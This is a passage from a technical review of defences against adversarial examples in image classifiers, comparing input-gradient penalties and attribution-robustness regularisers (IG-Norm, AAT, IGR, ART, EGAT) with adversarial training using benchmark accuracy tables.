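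Their clearest evidence comes from artificial images in which the region that determines the class is known. A network has to use that region to classify the images accurately, so a faithful map should highlight it. Adversarial training raised the share of the region that the map highlighted from 44% to 65%. It also raised the share of highlighted pixels that fell inside the region from 16% to 31%, so most were still outside it.

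## Can a simple penalty on input gradients replace adversarial training?

A penalty on input gradients has come close to replacing adversarial training in one well-tested case, a vision transformer on ImageNet. Compared with adversarial training, it lost less than five percentage points of robust accuracy and took 63% of the training time. It is also the simplest explanation-focused defence. It uses only the gradient at the clean image, so unlike adversarial training and IG-Norm, it needs no attack during training.

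### From the worst case to a penalty

Close to an image, the loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation δ changes it by the sum of each pixel's movement times that pixel's gradient:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The usual budget limits each pixel separately, so moving one pixel leaves the others just as free to move. The attacker can therefore maximise each term on its own by moving pixel i the full distance ε in the direction that raises the loss. That term then equals ε times the absolute value of the gradient, and adding up the terms gives

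$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\left\|\nabla_x L(x)\right\|_1$$

For example, suppose three pixels have gradients of 3, −2 and 0.5, and the budget lets each pixel change by at most 0.1. The worst perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.55, or 0.1 times the gradient's 1-norm of 5.5. If the budget instead limits the perturbation's 2-norm to 0.1, the worst perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by 0.1 times the gradient's 2-norm, or about 0.36.

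*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this derivation to explain why tiny perturbations can raise the loss so much. The effects of random noise on different pixels mostly cancel, but an attacker chooses the change to each pixel so that the effects add up. If the gradients for all of the roughly 150,000 colour values in an ImageNet picture were equally large, the worst perturbation would raise the loss by about 390 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size.

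They also showed that, to a first approximation, training on an equal mix of clean images and single-step adversarial examples is the same as adding the penalty with weight ε/2. The clean loss is L and the adversarial loss is approximately L + ε‖∇L‖₁, so their average is L + (ε/2)‖∇L‖₁.

The approximation fails when the loss curves. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, write ω(ε) for the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed the linear estimate within the budget. If ℓ₀ is the lowest loss at which a mistake is possible, no perturbation within the budget can succeed when

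$$L(x)+\varepsilon\left\|\nabla_x L(x)\right\|_1+\omega(\varepsilon)<\ell_0$$

For cross-entropy, ℓ₀ is about 0.69. A clean loss of 0.1, a gradient term of 0.2 and an ω of 0.3 add up to 0.6, which is below ℓ₀, so the image is safe. If ω is 0.5 instead, the total is 0.8 and the guarantee no longer holds. The penalty targets only the gradient term, so its success also depends on ω staying small.

### From generalisation to defence

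The input-gradient penalty is much older than adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, penalised networks' sensitivity to their input to improve their performance on new data.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a penalty on the squared 2-norm of the input gradient as a defence. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while one-step adversarial training roughly tripled it. They concluded that the penalty protected networks at least as well as adversarial training.

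Their evidence was thin, because they used small images of digits and letters and their accuracy tests relied on single-step attacks. They also used FGSM for adversarial training, and training with FGSM had left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with no accuracy under PGD. The penalised networks mainly resisted adversarial examples made against other networks, and were vulnerable to examples made against them.

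One result from a pilot study with 11 people has held up better. When an attack altered MNIST digits until the network misclassified them, people agreed with the penalised network's wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for an undefended network. Attacks on the penalised network more often had to make the image look like a different digit.

Finlay and Oberman wanted to use the penalty on large networks, where they found double backpropagation too slow. They replaced it with a finite difference. If s is the sign of the gradient at each pixel and h is a small step, then

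$$\left\|\nabla_x L(x)\right\|_1\approx\frac{L(x+hs)-L(x)}{h}$$

The program computes s with one backward pass, holds it fixed, and then differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights like any other loss, so it never has to differentiate a gradient. The tested version also rescaled s and squared the penalty. On CIFAR-10 networks, it was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

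The formula also shows that the penalty is close to one-step adversarial training. If we set h = ε and omit the squaring, adding ε times the right-hand side to the clean loss gives L(x + εs), the loss used in FGSM training. FGSM training therefore uses the increase in loss over the whole perturbation budget ε, whereas a gradient penalty uses the slope over a tiny step.

Finlay and Oberman attacked each CIFAR-10 network with PGD and three other methods, and counted an image as misclassified if any of them succeeded:

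| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

They put adversarial training's advantage at about 5 points. At 8/255, that is correct for the network adversarially trained with the smaller budget, but the one trained for 8/255 was nearly 13 points ahead of the penalised network. On ImageNet, they used a 2-norm penalty and did not compare the result with an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the penalised network's top five predictions included the correct label for only 4% of images.

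### Near parity on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, went back to double backpropagation and the plain 1-norm. They minimised

$$0.8\,L(x)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\left\|\nabla_x L(x)\right\|_1$$

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 is there because the network receives pixel values divided by σ, so a change of ε in the picture becomes a change of ε/σ in the input. Relative to the clean loss, the penalty has 1.5 times the weight that the first-order derivation gives it.

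They trained a Swin-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, and compared it with one trained against 3-step PGD. The accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Passes | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2 | 0.749 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 5 | 1.848 |
| Adversarial, 3 PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 8 | 2.943 |

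At a perturbation size of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy, with slightly better clean accuracy. Training with the penalty took 2.47 times as long as ordinary training, almost exactly as expected from the number of passes. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and training for another 30 epochs raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

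Several checks make it unlikely that the penalised network relies on gradient masking, as defences based on small gradients often have. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the iterations of its other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. The penalised network also kept 63.59% accuracy on perturbations made for the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% on those made for itself, under 100-step PGD. If it had been masking its gradients, the perturbations made for the other network would probably have done more damage than its own.

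### Why the activation function matters

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their success mainly to smooth activations. Swin-B uses GELU, which has nearly the same shape as ReLU but no kink. To test the explanation, they took an ImageNet ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or with a similar smooth function called SiLU, and briefly retrained it to recover its accuracy. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with each defence and ran AutoAttack at 4/255:

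| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the input-gradient penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training. The ReLU network could not learn the task at this penalty strength.

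A network with a single unit, a(10x − 1), illustrates the problem. If the activation a is ReLU, the output is flat at x = 0, so the penalty there is zero, even though the output starts to rise at x = 0.1. A slight change to the weights leaves the slope at zero, so the penalty provides no information about the nearby rise during training. If a is SiLU, the slope at x = 0 is already about 0.7, so the penalty reflects the nearby rise and changes smoothly with the weights.

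In a deep ReLU network, each update can switch many units on or off, and the input gradient jumps whenever one switches. A step that should reduce the penalty may therefore increase it. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it evaluates the loss at the perturbed image, and the loss is continuous.

But ReLU doesn't rule out gradient penalties. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, argued that the jumps are not a big problem in practice, and Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used ReLU. The ResNet-50 failed under one training recipe, with the penalty at the strength needed to rival adversarial training. Even smooth networks collapsed when the learning rate started too high or the optimiser didn't adapt its step size to each weight, so different settings might have helped the ReLU network too.

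Adversarial training works better with a moderately sharp activation function than with the smoothest one. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation bends. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, compared with 0.5 for SiLU and infinity for ReLU, which has a kink. They trained each network only once and did not test gradient penalties, for which the best value could be different.

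### Pointing the gradient at edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested whether the gradient's direction matters, apart from its size. In both of their robust transformers, the gradient was largest along image edges, with a correlation of about 0.56 on a logarithmic scale. In the ordinary transformer, the correlation was −0.45.

They dropped the norm penalty and trained a network to align its gradients with the edges. The added term was

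$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,E(x)\big)$$

where f_t is the score of a class t, drawn at random with likelier classes favoured, and E(x) measures how abruptly the picture changes at each pixel. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 62% of what adversarial training achieved, and 76.80% clean accuracy.

The term does not constrain the gradient's size, so this suggests that the gradient's direction matters independently of its size. But training may still have shrunk the gradients as a side effect, and smaller gradients accounted for most of Noack and colleagues' gain on MNIST.

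A variant that aligned only the absolute values of the gradients with the edges gave no robustness. The network met this objective with gradients that traced the edges but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel. Many attribution maps display only absolute values, so such a network could produce a sensible-looking map and still be vulnerable to input perturbations.

### Away from the clean image

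The gradient penalty falls further behind adversarial training as the perturbation grows. It trailed by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The gaps at the two smaller budgets might be wider if the adversarially trained network had trained for those budgets instead of 4/255.

The two robust transformers have the same average gradient 2-norm at clean images, 0.31, and nearly the same average curvature (0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training). The ordinary network's average curvature is about a million. But the penalised network's gradient and curvature grow faster between a clean image and an attacked one, and its loss ends up higher than the adversarially trained network's. The penalty controls the loss surface at the training images, while adversarial training also controls it at the perturbed images an attack produces.

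Adding random noise to the images before computing the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy only slightly, from 51.66% to 52.04%. Applying the penalty to PGD examples gave 56.49%, slightly more than adversarial training. But that version requires running the attack that the penalty was meant to avoid, and its training started from the adversarially trained network.

The CIFAR-10 results compare the penalty with an adversarially trained baseline that seems weak. At 8/255, an 18-layer network kept 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training, and the penalised network was 8 points more accurate on clean images. But Pan and Yao got 50.5% from PGD training of an 18-layer network, so the penalty may be about 11 points behind adversarial training done well.

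On ImageNet, both defences started from a transformer already trained on clean images, which cut the training from 300 epochs to 100. Nobody has shown that the penalty works as well on ImageNet when training starts from random weights. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the ImageNet result in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for near parity still comes from one team's experiments.

Recent work has instead looked for penalties that need less computation. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises how far a perturbation can move any single class score. It computes the penalty only once every few updates, so training takes almost no extra time. It reports better robustness on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but only under FGSM and PGD attacks.

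Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, avoid input gradients. Their method uses the pattern of active units in a ReLU network's forward pass to find the directions the network amplifies most, then penalises the network's response along them. On MNIST, it used as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. It matched 3-step PGD training for perturbations of up to 2% of the image's 2-norm but did worse on larger ones. They do not claim that it works on larger images.

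### A cheaper rival

One-step adversarial training takes four passes per update, one fewer than the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it to train a Swin-B, with a random start. At epoch 43, the network's accuracy under 10-step PGD was only 0.8 points below that of the penalised network. It then suffered catastrophic overfitting, which the penalised network never did, and by epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

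On this transformer, the penalty's main advantage over one-step training was stability, and newer one-step methods are more stable. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao measured 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM, 8 percentage points higher than the penalty's accuracy with a similar network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not compare the penalty with N-FGSM or its successors on ImageNet.

Starting from a robust network also makes one-step training more stable. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, adapted an adversarially trained Swin-B to new datasets with plain FGSM. The network did not collapse at 4/255 or 8/255. On average, it was 0.39 and 1.39 points less robust, respectively, than with 7-step PGD, and training took a quarter of the time. That time excludes the original adversarial training, which anyone who can download a robust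 network can skip.

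## Have later attribution regularisers fixed the weaknesses of IG-Norm?

Later attribution regularisers have fixed some of IG-Norm's weaknesses. They keep explanations more stable under attack, and one needs little enough compute to train on ImageNet. But a penalty on explanations is still not a good defence for predictions. As far as the experiments can separate the two effects, networks trained with these methods resist attacks on their predictions mainly because they also learn to classify perturbed images, as in adversarial training, rather than because of the penalty.

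### Measuring change by correlation

IG-Norm limits the size of the attributions that a perturbation creates, which doesn't stop pixels from changing rank. FAR, the 2020 framework of Ivankay and colleagues, lets the designer choose another measure. With S for the attribution map, T for a target map and d for any smooth measure of how different two maps are, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\big(S(x'),\,T(x)\big)\right]$$

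The target is normally the clean image's own map, but it could also be one drawn by an expert. A second version computes the classification loss on the perturbed image too, as IG-Sum-Norm does.

For their own methods, Ivankay and colleagues used IG maps that start from a black image and set d to (1 − r)/2, where r is Pearson's correlation between the two maps. They call the first version AAT and the second AdvAAT. They tested predictions with 40 steps of PGD and averaged three runs:

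| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Top pixels kept | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.9% | 92.7% | 52% | 0.19 |
| MNIST | AAT | 98.4% | 0.0% | 76% | 0.72 |
| MNIST | AdvAAT | 98.7% | 77.1% | 77% | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.3% | 43.9% | 66% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | AAT | 73.7% | 0.4% | 86% | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdvAAT | 72.2% | 24.9% | 90% | 0.71 |
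| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 80.0% | 68.2% | 81% | 0.78 |
| Restricted ImageNet | AAT | 88.4% | 0.02% | 91% | 0.78 |
| Restricted ImageNet | AdvAAT | 80.2% | 61.1% | 90% | 0.79 |

AAT's networks had stable explanations but almost no protection for their predictions. To see how this can happen, suppose three pixels have attributions of 4, 2 and 1. By completeness, they raise the class score by a total of 7. A perturbation that shrinks the attributions to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 cuts that rise to 0.7, which could easily let another class win. AAT's penalty is still zero, because the two maps are perfectly correlated. A penalty on the 1-norm of their difference would have measured a change of 6.3.

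AdvAAT's protection for predictions therefore comes from its classification loss, and the explanation term seems to weaken that protection. Ivankay and colleagues found AdvAAT less accurate under attack than adversarial training on all five datasets they tried. On Fashion-MNIST, raising λ made explanations steadier but lowered accuracy under attack.

The explanation scores may also be too high, because Ivankay and colleagues' attribution attack took only 7 steps and used the same settings in training and testing. Wang and Kong later trained their own AdvAAT networks and attacked the explanations with 200 steps. On MNIST, AdvAAT still kept 51.7% of its top pixels, compared with 34.4% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, AdvAAT kept 72.1% and adversarial training 72.2%.

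### Measuring change by angle

Wang and Kong's own method, published in 2022, compares the directions of the two maps instead. Their integrated gradients regulariser, IGR, is added to an adversarial training loss:

$$L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\mathrm{IG}(0,x),\,\mathrm{IG}(0,x')\big)\Big)$$

Here 0 is a black image and x′ is the adversarial example already used in the training loss. Reusing x′ avoids running a second attack, but the penalty applies to the image that most raises the loss, which may not be the one that most changes the explanation.

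Like Kendall's tau, cosine similarity ignores the scale of the maps, but it also has a gradient to train on, which tau lacks. Wang and Kong also prove that if one perturbed map has a higher cosine similarity to the original than another does, its expected tau is at least as high. The proof requires that no attribution is negative and that a chain of small changes leads from the closer map to the more distant one. Each change must swap two values or shrink one, and none may raise the cosine. Wang and Kong found such a chain at least 80% of the time in simulations, but these used at most 10 features, while images have hundreds or thousands.

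The theorem concerns averages, so individual maps can be exceptions. If the earlier attributions of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 change to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, tau falls to 0.33, but the cosine is still 0.97. If they change to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 instead, the order stays the same, so tau is 1, but the cosine falls to 0.80. IGR would penalise the second change more heavily, although only the first reorders the pixels.

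Wang and Kong prefer the cosine to Pearson's correlation because Pearson's correlation becomes unstable when a map's values are nearly equal. For example, the two-pixel maps (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00) have a cosine above 0.999 but a Pearson correlation of −1. This sensitivity to small changes could well make training harder. But Kendall's tau is also −1 here, so Pearson's correlation reflects rank better than the cosine does in the case they object to.

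They acknowledge that the cosine term can't protect predictions, because it doesn't limit how far the attributions shrink. They therefore pair it with an adversarial loss.

### Weighting the pixels

IG-Norm penalises a given change in attribution equally on every pixel. It also uses only the loss, and does not account for which other class the network might confuse with the correct one. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) adds two penalties to address these weaknesses.

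The first is contrastive. It turns the IG maps of the correct class and its strongest rival into probability distributions over the pixels, T and N, and compares each with the uniform distribution U:

$$R_1=\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,N)-\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,T)$$

Reducing R₁ concentrates the correct class's map on a few pixels and spreads the rival's map evenly. The reasoning is that an object usually fills only part of a picture.

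The second penalty weights each pixel's change. Let A be a pixel's attribution on the clean image and Δ the change that the perturbation causes. The pixel's penalty is

$$R_2=\begin{cases}|\Delta| & \text{if } \Delta \text{ and } A \text{ have opposite signs}\\ |A\,\Delta| & \text{if they have the same sign}\end{cases}$$

For a pixel with an attribution of 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 for a fall of 0.1 and 0.05 for a rise of 0.1. For a pixel with an attribution of 0.05, the penalty for the same rise is only 0.005. The method uses IG-Sum-Norm's attack to find a perturbed image, then adds both penalties to the classification loss on that image.

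Training with both the contrastive and weighted penalties kept 3 to 9 percentage points more of the top pixels than IG-Sum-Norm on the four datasets used to test IG-Norm. The largest gain was on Fashion-MNIST, from 72.08% to 81.50%. On MNIST, the network kept 76.62% of its top pixels with the contrastive penalty alone, 77.88% with the weighted penalty alone and 81.00% with both.

The tests of prediction robustness used 100 steps of PGD on the greyscale images and 40 on the colour ones. The new method's accuracy under attack was 1 to 5 points higher than IG-Sum-Norm's, but 1 to 3 points lower than adversarial training's on every dataset except the flowers. On the flowers, it classified 70 of the 136 test images correctly, compared with 57 for adversarial training. With a wider network, the counts were 101 and 95. The extra penalties may reduce overfitting when there are so few training photographs,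 but no experiment tests this. Removing either penalty lowered the number of correctly classified flower images by at most three, so most of the protection again seems to come from the loss on perturbed images.

The paper also wrongly claims that neither penalty can be negative, and uses this to argue that its objective is a surrogate for Mądry and colleagues' objective. The contrastive penalty, R₁, is negative whenever training achieves its aim. For example, with four pixels, a uniform rival map and a correct-class map of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), R₁ is about −0.43. The mistake has little practical effect because the objective already includes the loss on the perturbed image.

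Ten people chose which of three maps best matched the object in a picture. For flowers, seven chose the new method, three chose IG-Sum-Norm and none chose adversarial training. For MNIST digits, four chose the new method and three chose each of the others. The new method's flower maps therefore probably look better, but the digit result could easily be chance.

### Matching the gradient to the picture

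Adversarially robust networks tend to have input gradients that resemble the image. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, made this resemblance the training target. Their method, ART, rests on a short argument. Write g(x) for the gradient of the correct class's score. If g(x) is close to x for every image within the budget, the gradients at two neighbouring images must also be close to each other:

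$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\;\le\;2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\varepsilon$$

The bound is correct but can be very loose. A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so the left-hand side is zero, but the right-hand side is still large for most images because one fixed gradient can't resemble all of them.

In training, ART replaces the distance with d = 1 − cos, which compares only directions. It also brings in the gradient g_c of the strongest wrong class c, which should resemble the image less than the correct class's gradient does:

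$$A(x)=\ln\Big(1+\exp\big[d(g(x),x)-d(g_c(x),x)\big]\Big)$$

Each update first searches for the perturbed image with the highest A. It then reduces the classification loss plus λA on that image.

Singh and colleagues attacked predictions with 40 steps of PGD:

| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, ART | Top pixels kept, adversarial training | Top pixels kept, ART |
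|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.07% | 37.58% | 69.00% | 92.90% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 50.12% | 43.56% | 39.67% | 61.37% |
| Traffic signs | 87.49% | 84.66% | 86.13% | 91.96% |
| Flowers | 69.85% | 33.08% | 80.84% | 79.84% |

The ART paper describes the method's resistance to adversarial examples as comparable to that of adversarial training, but on the Flowers dataset ART was less than half as good. ART had slightly higher clean accuracy than adversarial training on all four datasets, and its explanations were far more stable on CIFAR-10.

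Their comparison with IG-Norm is unfair because they took IG-Norm's scores from the original paper, which used a smaller network. On flowers, adversarial training alone kept 55.87% of the top pixels with the smaller network and 80.84% with their larger one. That 25-point difference is larger than any gain IG-Norm made over adversarial training.

How well ART works also depends on the images. Black pixels add nothing to the match between gradient and image, so the penalty gives no direct target for the gradient there. When Ivankay and colleagues trained a model with ART on MNIST, only 2.6% of its predictions survived PGD. On Restricted ImageNet, 67.7% survived, almost the same as with adversarial training. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* describes a related problem in which matching the gradient to the image pulls attribution towards the background if the object is darker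 than its surroundings.

ART perturbs images to misalign the gradient rather than to raise the classification loss, so it does not include the usual adversarial loss. But it still trains the network to classify the perturbed images. None of these experiments removes the alignment term, so its contribution to prediction robustness is unknown.

### Aligning neighbouring gradients

IG-Norm and ART both need an attack on gradients at every update, which restricts them to small datasets or small networks. In *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2023), Joo, Jeong and colleagues dropped the attack and compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at one random point nearby.

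They began with a flaw in penalties on the plain distance between two gradients. Multiply the weights of a network's last layer by 0.1, along with any bias terms. Every class score shrinks tenfold, so the predictions stay the same. The distance between any two gradients also shrinks tenfold, but their directions don't change, and a map rescaled for display looks exactly as it did before. A network can therefore reduce such a penalty without making its explanations any steadier. Penalties on curvature have the same flaw. The cosine between the gradients avoids it, so Joo and colleagues minimise

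$$L(x)+\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\Big(1-\cos\big(g(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big)\Big)+\lambda_2\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\right]$$

with δ drawn at random from within the budget. They kept the distance term because the cosine alone can make training unstable. When its weight was too large, the maps highlighted edges whatever the input. Those maps were very stable and explained very little.

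The cosine term is nearly the same as GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion had designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting. GradAlign compares gradients of the loss, whereas Joo and colleagues compare gradients of the correct class's score and don't train on adversarial examples.

Training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 took 4.1 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 26 times for ART. This shorter training time made it practical to train on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes with 1,300 training images each. Joo and colleagues call this the first test of explanation robustness on anything larger than CIFAR-10, but Ivankay and colleagues had already used Restricted ImageNet in 2020.

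Their main test rebuilds a picture from a black image by adding pixels in order of attribution, and averages the probability of the correct class along the way. A higher score means that the map put the useful pixels first. They repeated this with maps that a 100-step attack had pushed towards the shape of a picture frame, using a budget of 2/255:

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Score, original map | Score, attacked map |
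|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.0% | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Curvature penalty | 93.3% | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance only | 93.3% | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance and cosine | 93.0% | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 79.0% | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | Curvature penalty | 78.9% | 42.4 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | Distance only | 78.0% | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | Distance and cosine | 78.0% | 45.2 | 37.0 |

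On CIFAR-10, the new method's attacked maps ranked pixels about as well as the original maps from the network trained with the distance term alone. The cosine term helped less on ImageNet-100, adding 1.6 points on attacked maps. Both improvements came with little loss of clean accuracy, an advantage over methods that train on adversarial examples.

Joo and colleagues did not test their method against attacks on predictions, so they have not shown that it defends against them. Chen, Huang and colleagues' penalty on random changes to the map hardly changed accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when added to adversarial training, and a penalty that samples random neighbours may do no better at defending predictions. Mehrpanah and colleagues reduce the overhead further by using no penalty and steadying attributions through the choice of learning rate.

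### Adding an angle penalty to adversarial training

Wang and Kong provide the best test of whether an explanation term adds anything to adversarial training, because they trained each network with and without IGR and kept the other settings the same. They used three adversarial losses: the one from Mądry and colleagues, TRADES, and MART, which is related to TRADES but puts more weight on images the network classifies with low confidence.

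| Training | MNIST, top pixels kept | Fashion-MNIST, top pixels kept | CIFAR-10, top pixels kept | CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 34.35% | 32.00% | 72.21% | 37.56% |
| Adversarial with IGR | 33.40% | 53.36% | 73.37% | 38.21% |
| TRADES | 36.37% | 57.01% | 78.28% | 55.02% |
| TRADES with IGR | 56.13% | 80.62% | 80.26% | 54.65% |
| MART | 32.50% | 58.57% | 76.11% | 56.05% |
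| MART with IGR | 37.34% | 57.97% | 76.56% | 56.47% |

On the greyscale datasets, IGR made a large difference to the explanations of TRADES networks. With the other two losses, its effect ranged from a slight drop to a 21-point gain. On CIFAR-10, it added at most 2 points. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 46.71% of its top pixels, so adversarial training alone had already provided most of the improvement.

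The effect on predictions was small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD changed by −0.4 to +0.7 points, which could be ordinary variation between training runs. On Fashion-MNIST it rose by 1 to 2 points, but with Mądry and colleagues' loss, clean accuracy fell from 89.75% to 80.98%.

Even these small gains are uncertain, because the attacks look weak. Wang and Kong tested with FGSM, 20-step PGD and an attack that targets the margin between classes, but not with AutoAttack. Their adversarially trained MNIST network kept 99.25% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept 93.2% under a single 40-step run. One of Wang and Kong's Fashion-MNIST networks was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. Their CIFAR-10 baseline accuracy of 37.56% is also low for an 18-layer network, since Pan and Yao measured 44.3% or more under the stronger AutoAttack.

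### Guiding explanations with brightness

In March 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combined several explanation terms in one objective. Their method, EGAT, explains predictions with Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer by their gradients and adds them up into a coarse heatmap. With Φ for the heatmap, f for the class probabilities and x′ for a PGD example, EGAT minimises

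$$L(x)+\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)+0.2\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2\Big]+\mathrm{BCE}\big(\Phi(x),M(x)\big)+R(x)$$

The loss on the clean image and the KL term amount to a form of TRADES. The next term keeps the heatmap steady under attack. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which here measures how far the heatmap is from a guide M. The last term, R, trains on blends of two images from the same class and encourages sparse heatmaps.

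The guide is a greyscale copy of the picture. This avoids paying people to mark the objects, but it trains the network to focus on whatever is bright, so a dark animal on snow would get the lowest target values. When Chen, Chen and colleagues used human-made guides instead, accuracy on photographs from an unfamiliar source (VOC2007) rose from 46.59% to 56.80%.

The EGAT tests used a 50-layer network and 10-step PGD with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. On Caltech101 photographs, EGAT kept 98.23% accuracy, compared with 77.43% for the best rival. On LabelMe, it kept 55.66%, and no rival kept more than 7.31%. IG-Norm kept 1.88% on LabelMe, less than ordinary training (4.24%).

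The baselines did not include plain PGD training or TRADES, so these margins mostly reflect the difference between training on PGD examples and not. The paper's ablation is more informative. The table gives averages over the four locations of Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs of wildlife. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls when the highlighted region is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only that region is left, so lower is better.

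| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 10.5% | 52.3 | 25.8 |
| EGAT without the adversarial terms | 86.1% | 21.5% | 59.0 | 20.8 |
| EGAT without the brightness guide | 83.6% | 52.3% | 55.3 | 37.3 |
| Full EGAT | 84.2% | 50.1% | 66.2 | 48.8 |

The adversarial terms account for most of the robustness, and accuracy under attack was slightly higher without the guide. Chen, Chen and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving the guide out when nobody needs the explanations. The network without the guide still had the term that steadies the heatmap, so the ablation doesn't measure what that term contributes.

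The guide's benefit to explanations is also mixed. On Terra Incognita, it raised comprehensiveness but made sufficiency worse. On the other benchmark, VLCS, it made both averages slightly worse.

EGAT's reported accuracy under attack is probably too high as well. The tests covered FGSM, a version of PGD with momentum and an attack based on a diffusion model, but not AutoAttack. An undefended network kept 38.51% accuracy on Caltech101 under the standard PGD test, so the attack probably missed many adversarial examples. On Terra Incognita, EGAT's accuracy under PGD fell to roughly 10–20% at the larger perturbation budgets.

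The paper reports that EGAT improves adversarial accuracy by 37% and takes 16% more training time per epoch, but it doesn't name the method it compares EGAT with. That method is very unlikely to be ordinary training, because even one PGD step per update would double the number of passes through the network.

### Suppressing features that LIME flags

In *Explainability-Guided Defense* (January 2026), Wang, Nayyem and colleagues use LIME explanations to decide which features a network should ignore. LIME hides random parts of an image, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the attributions.

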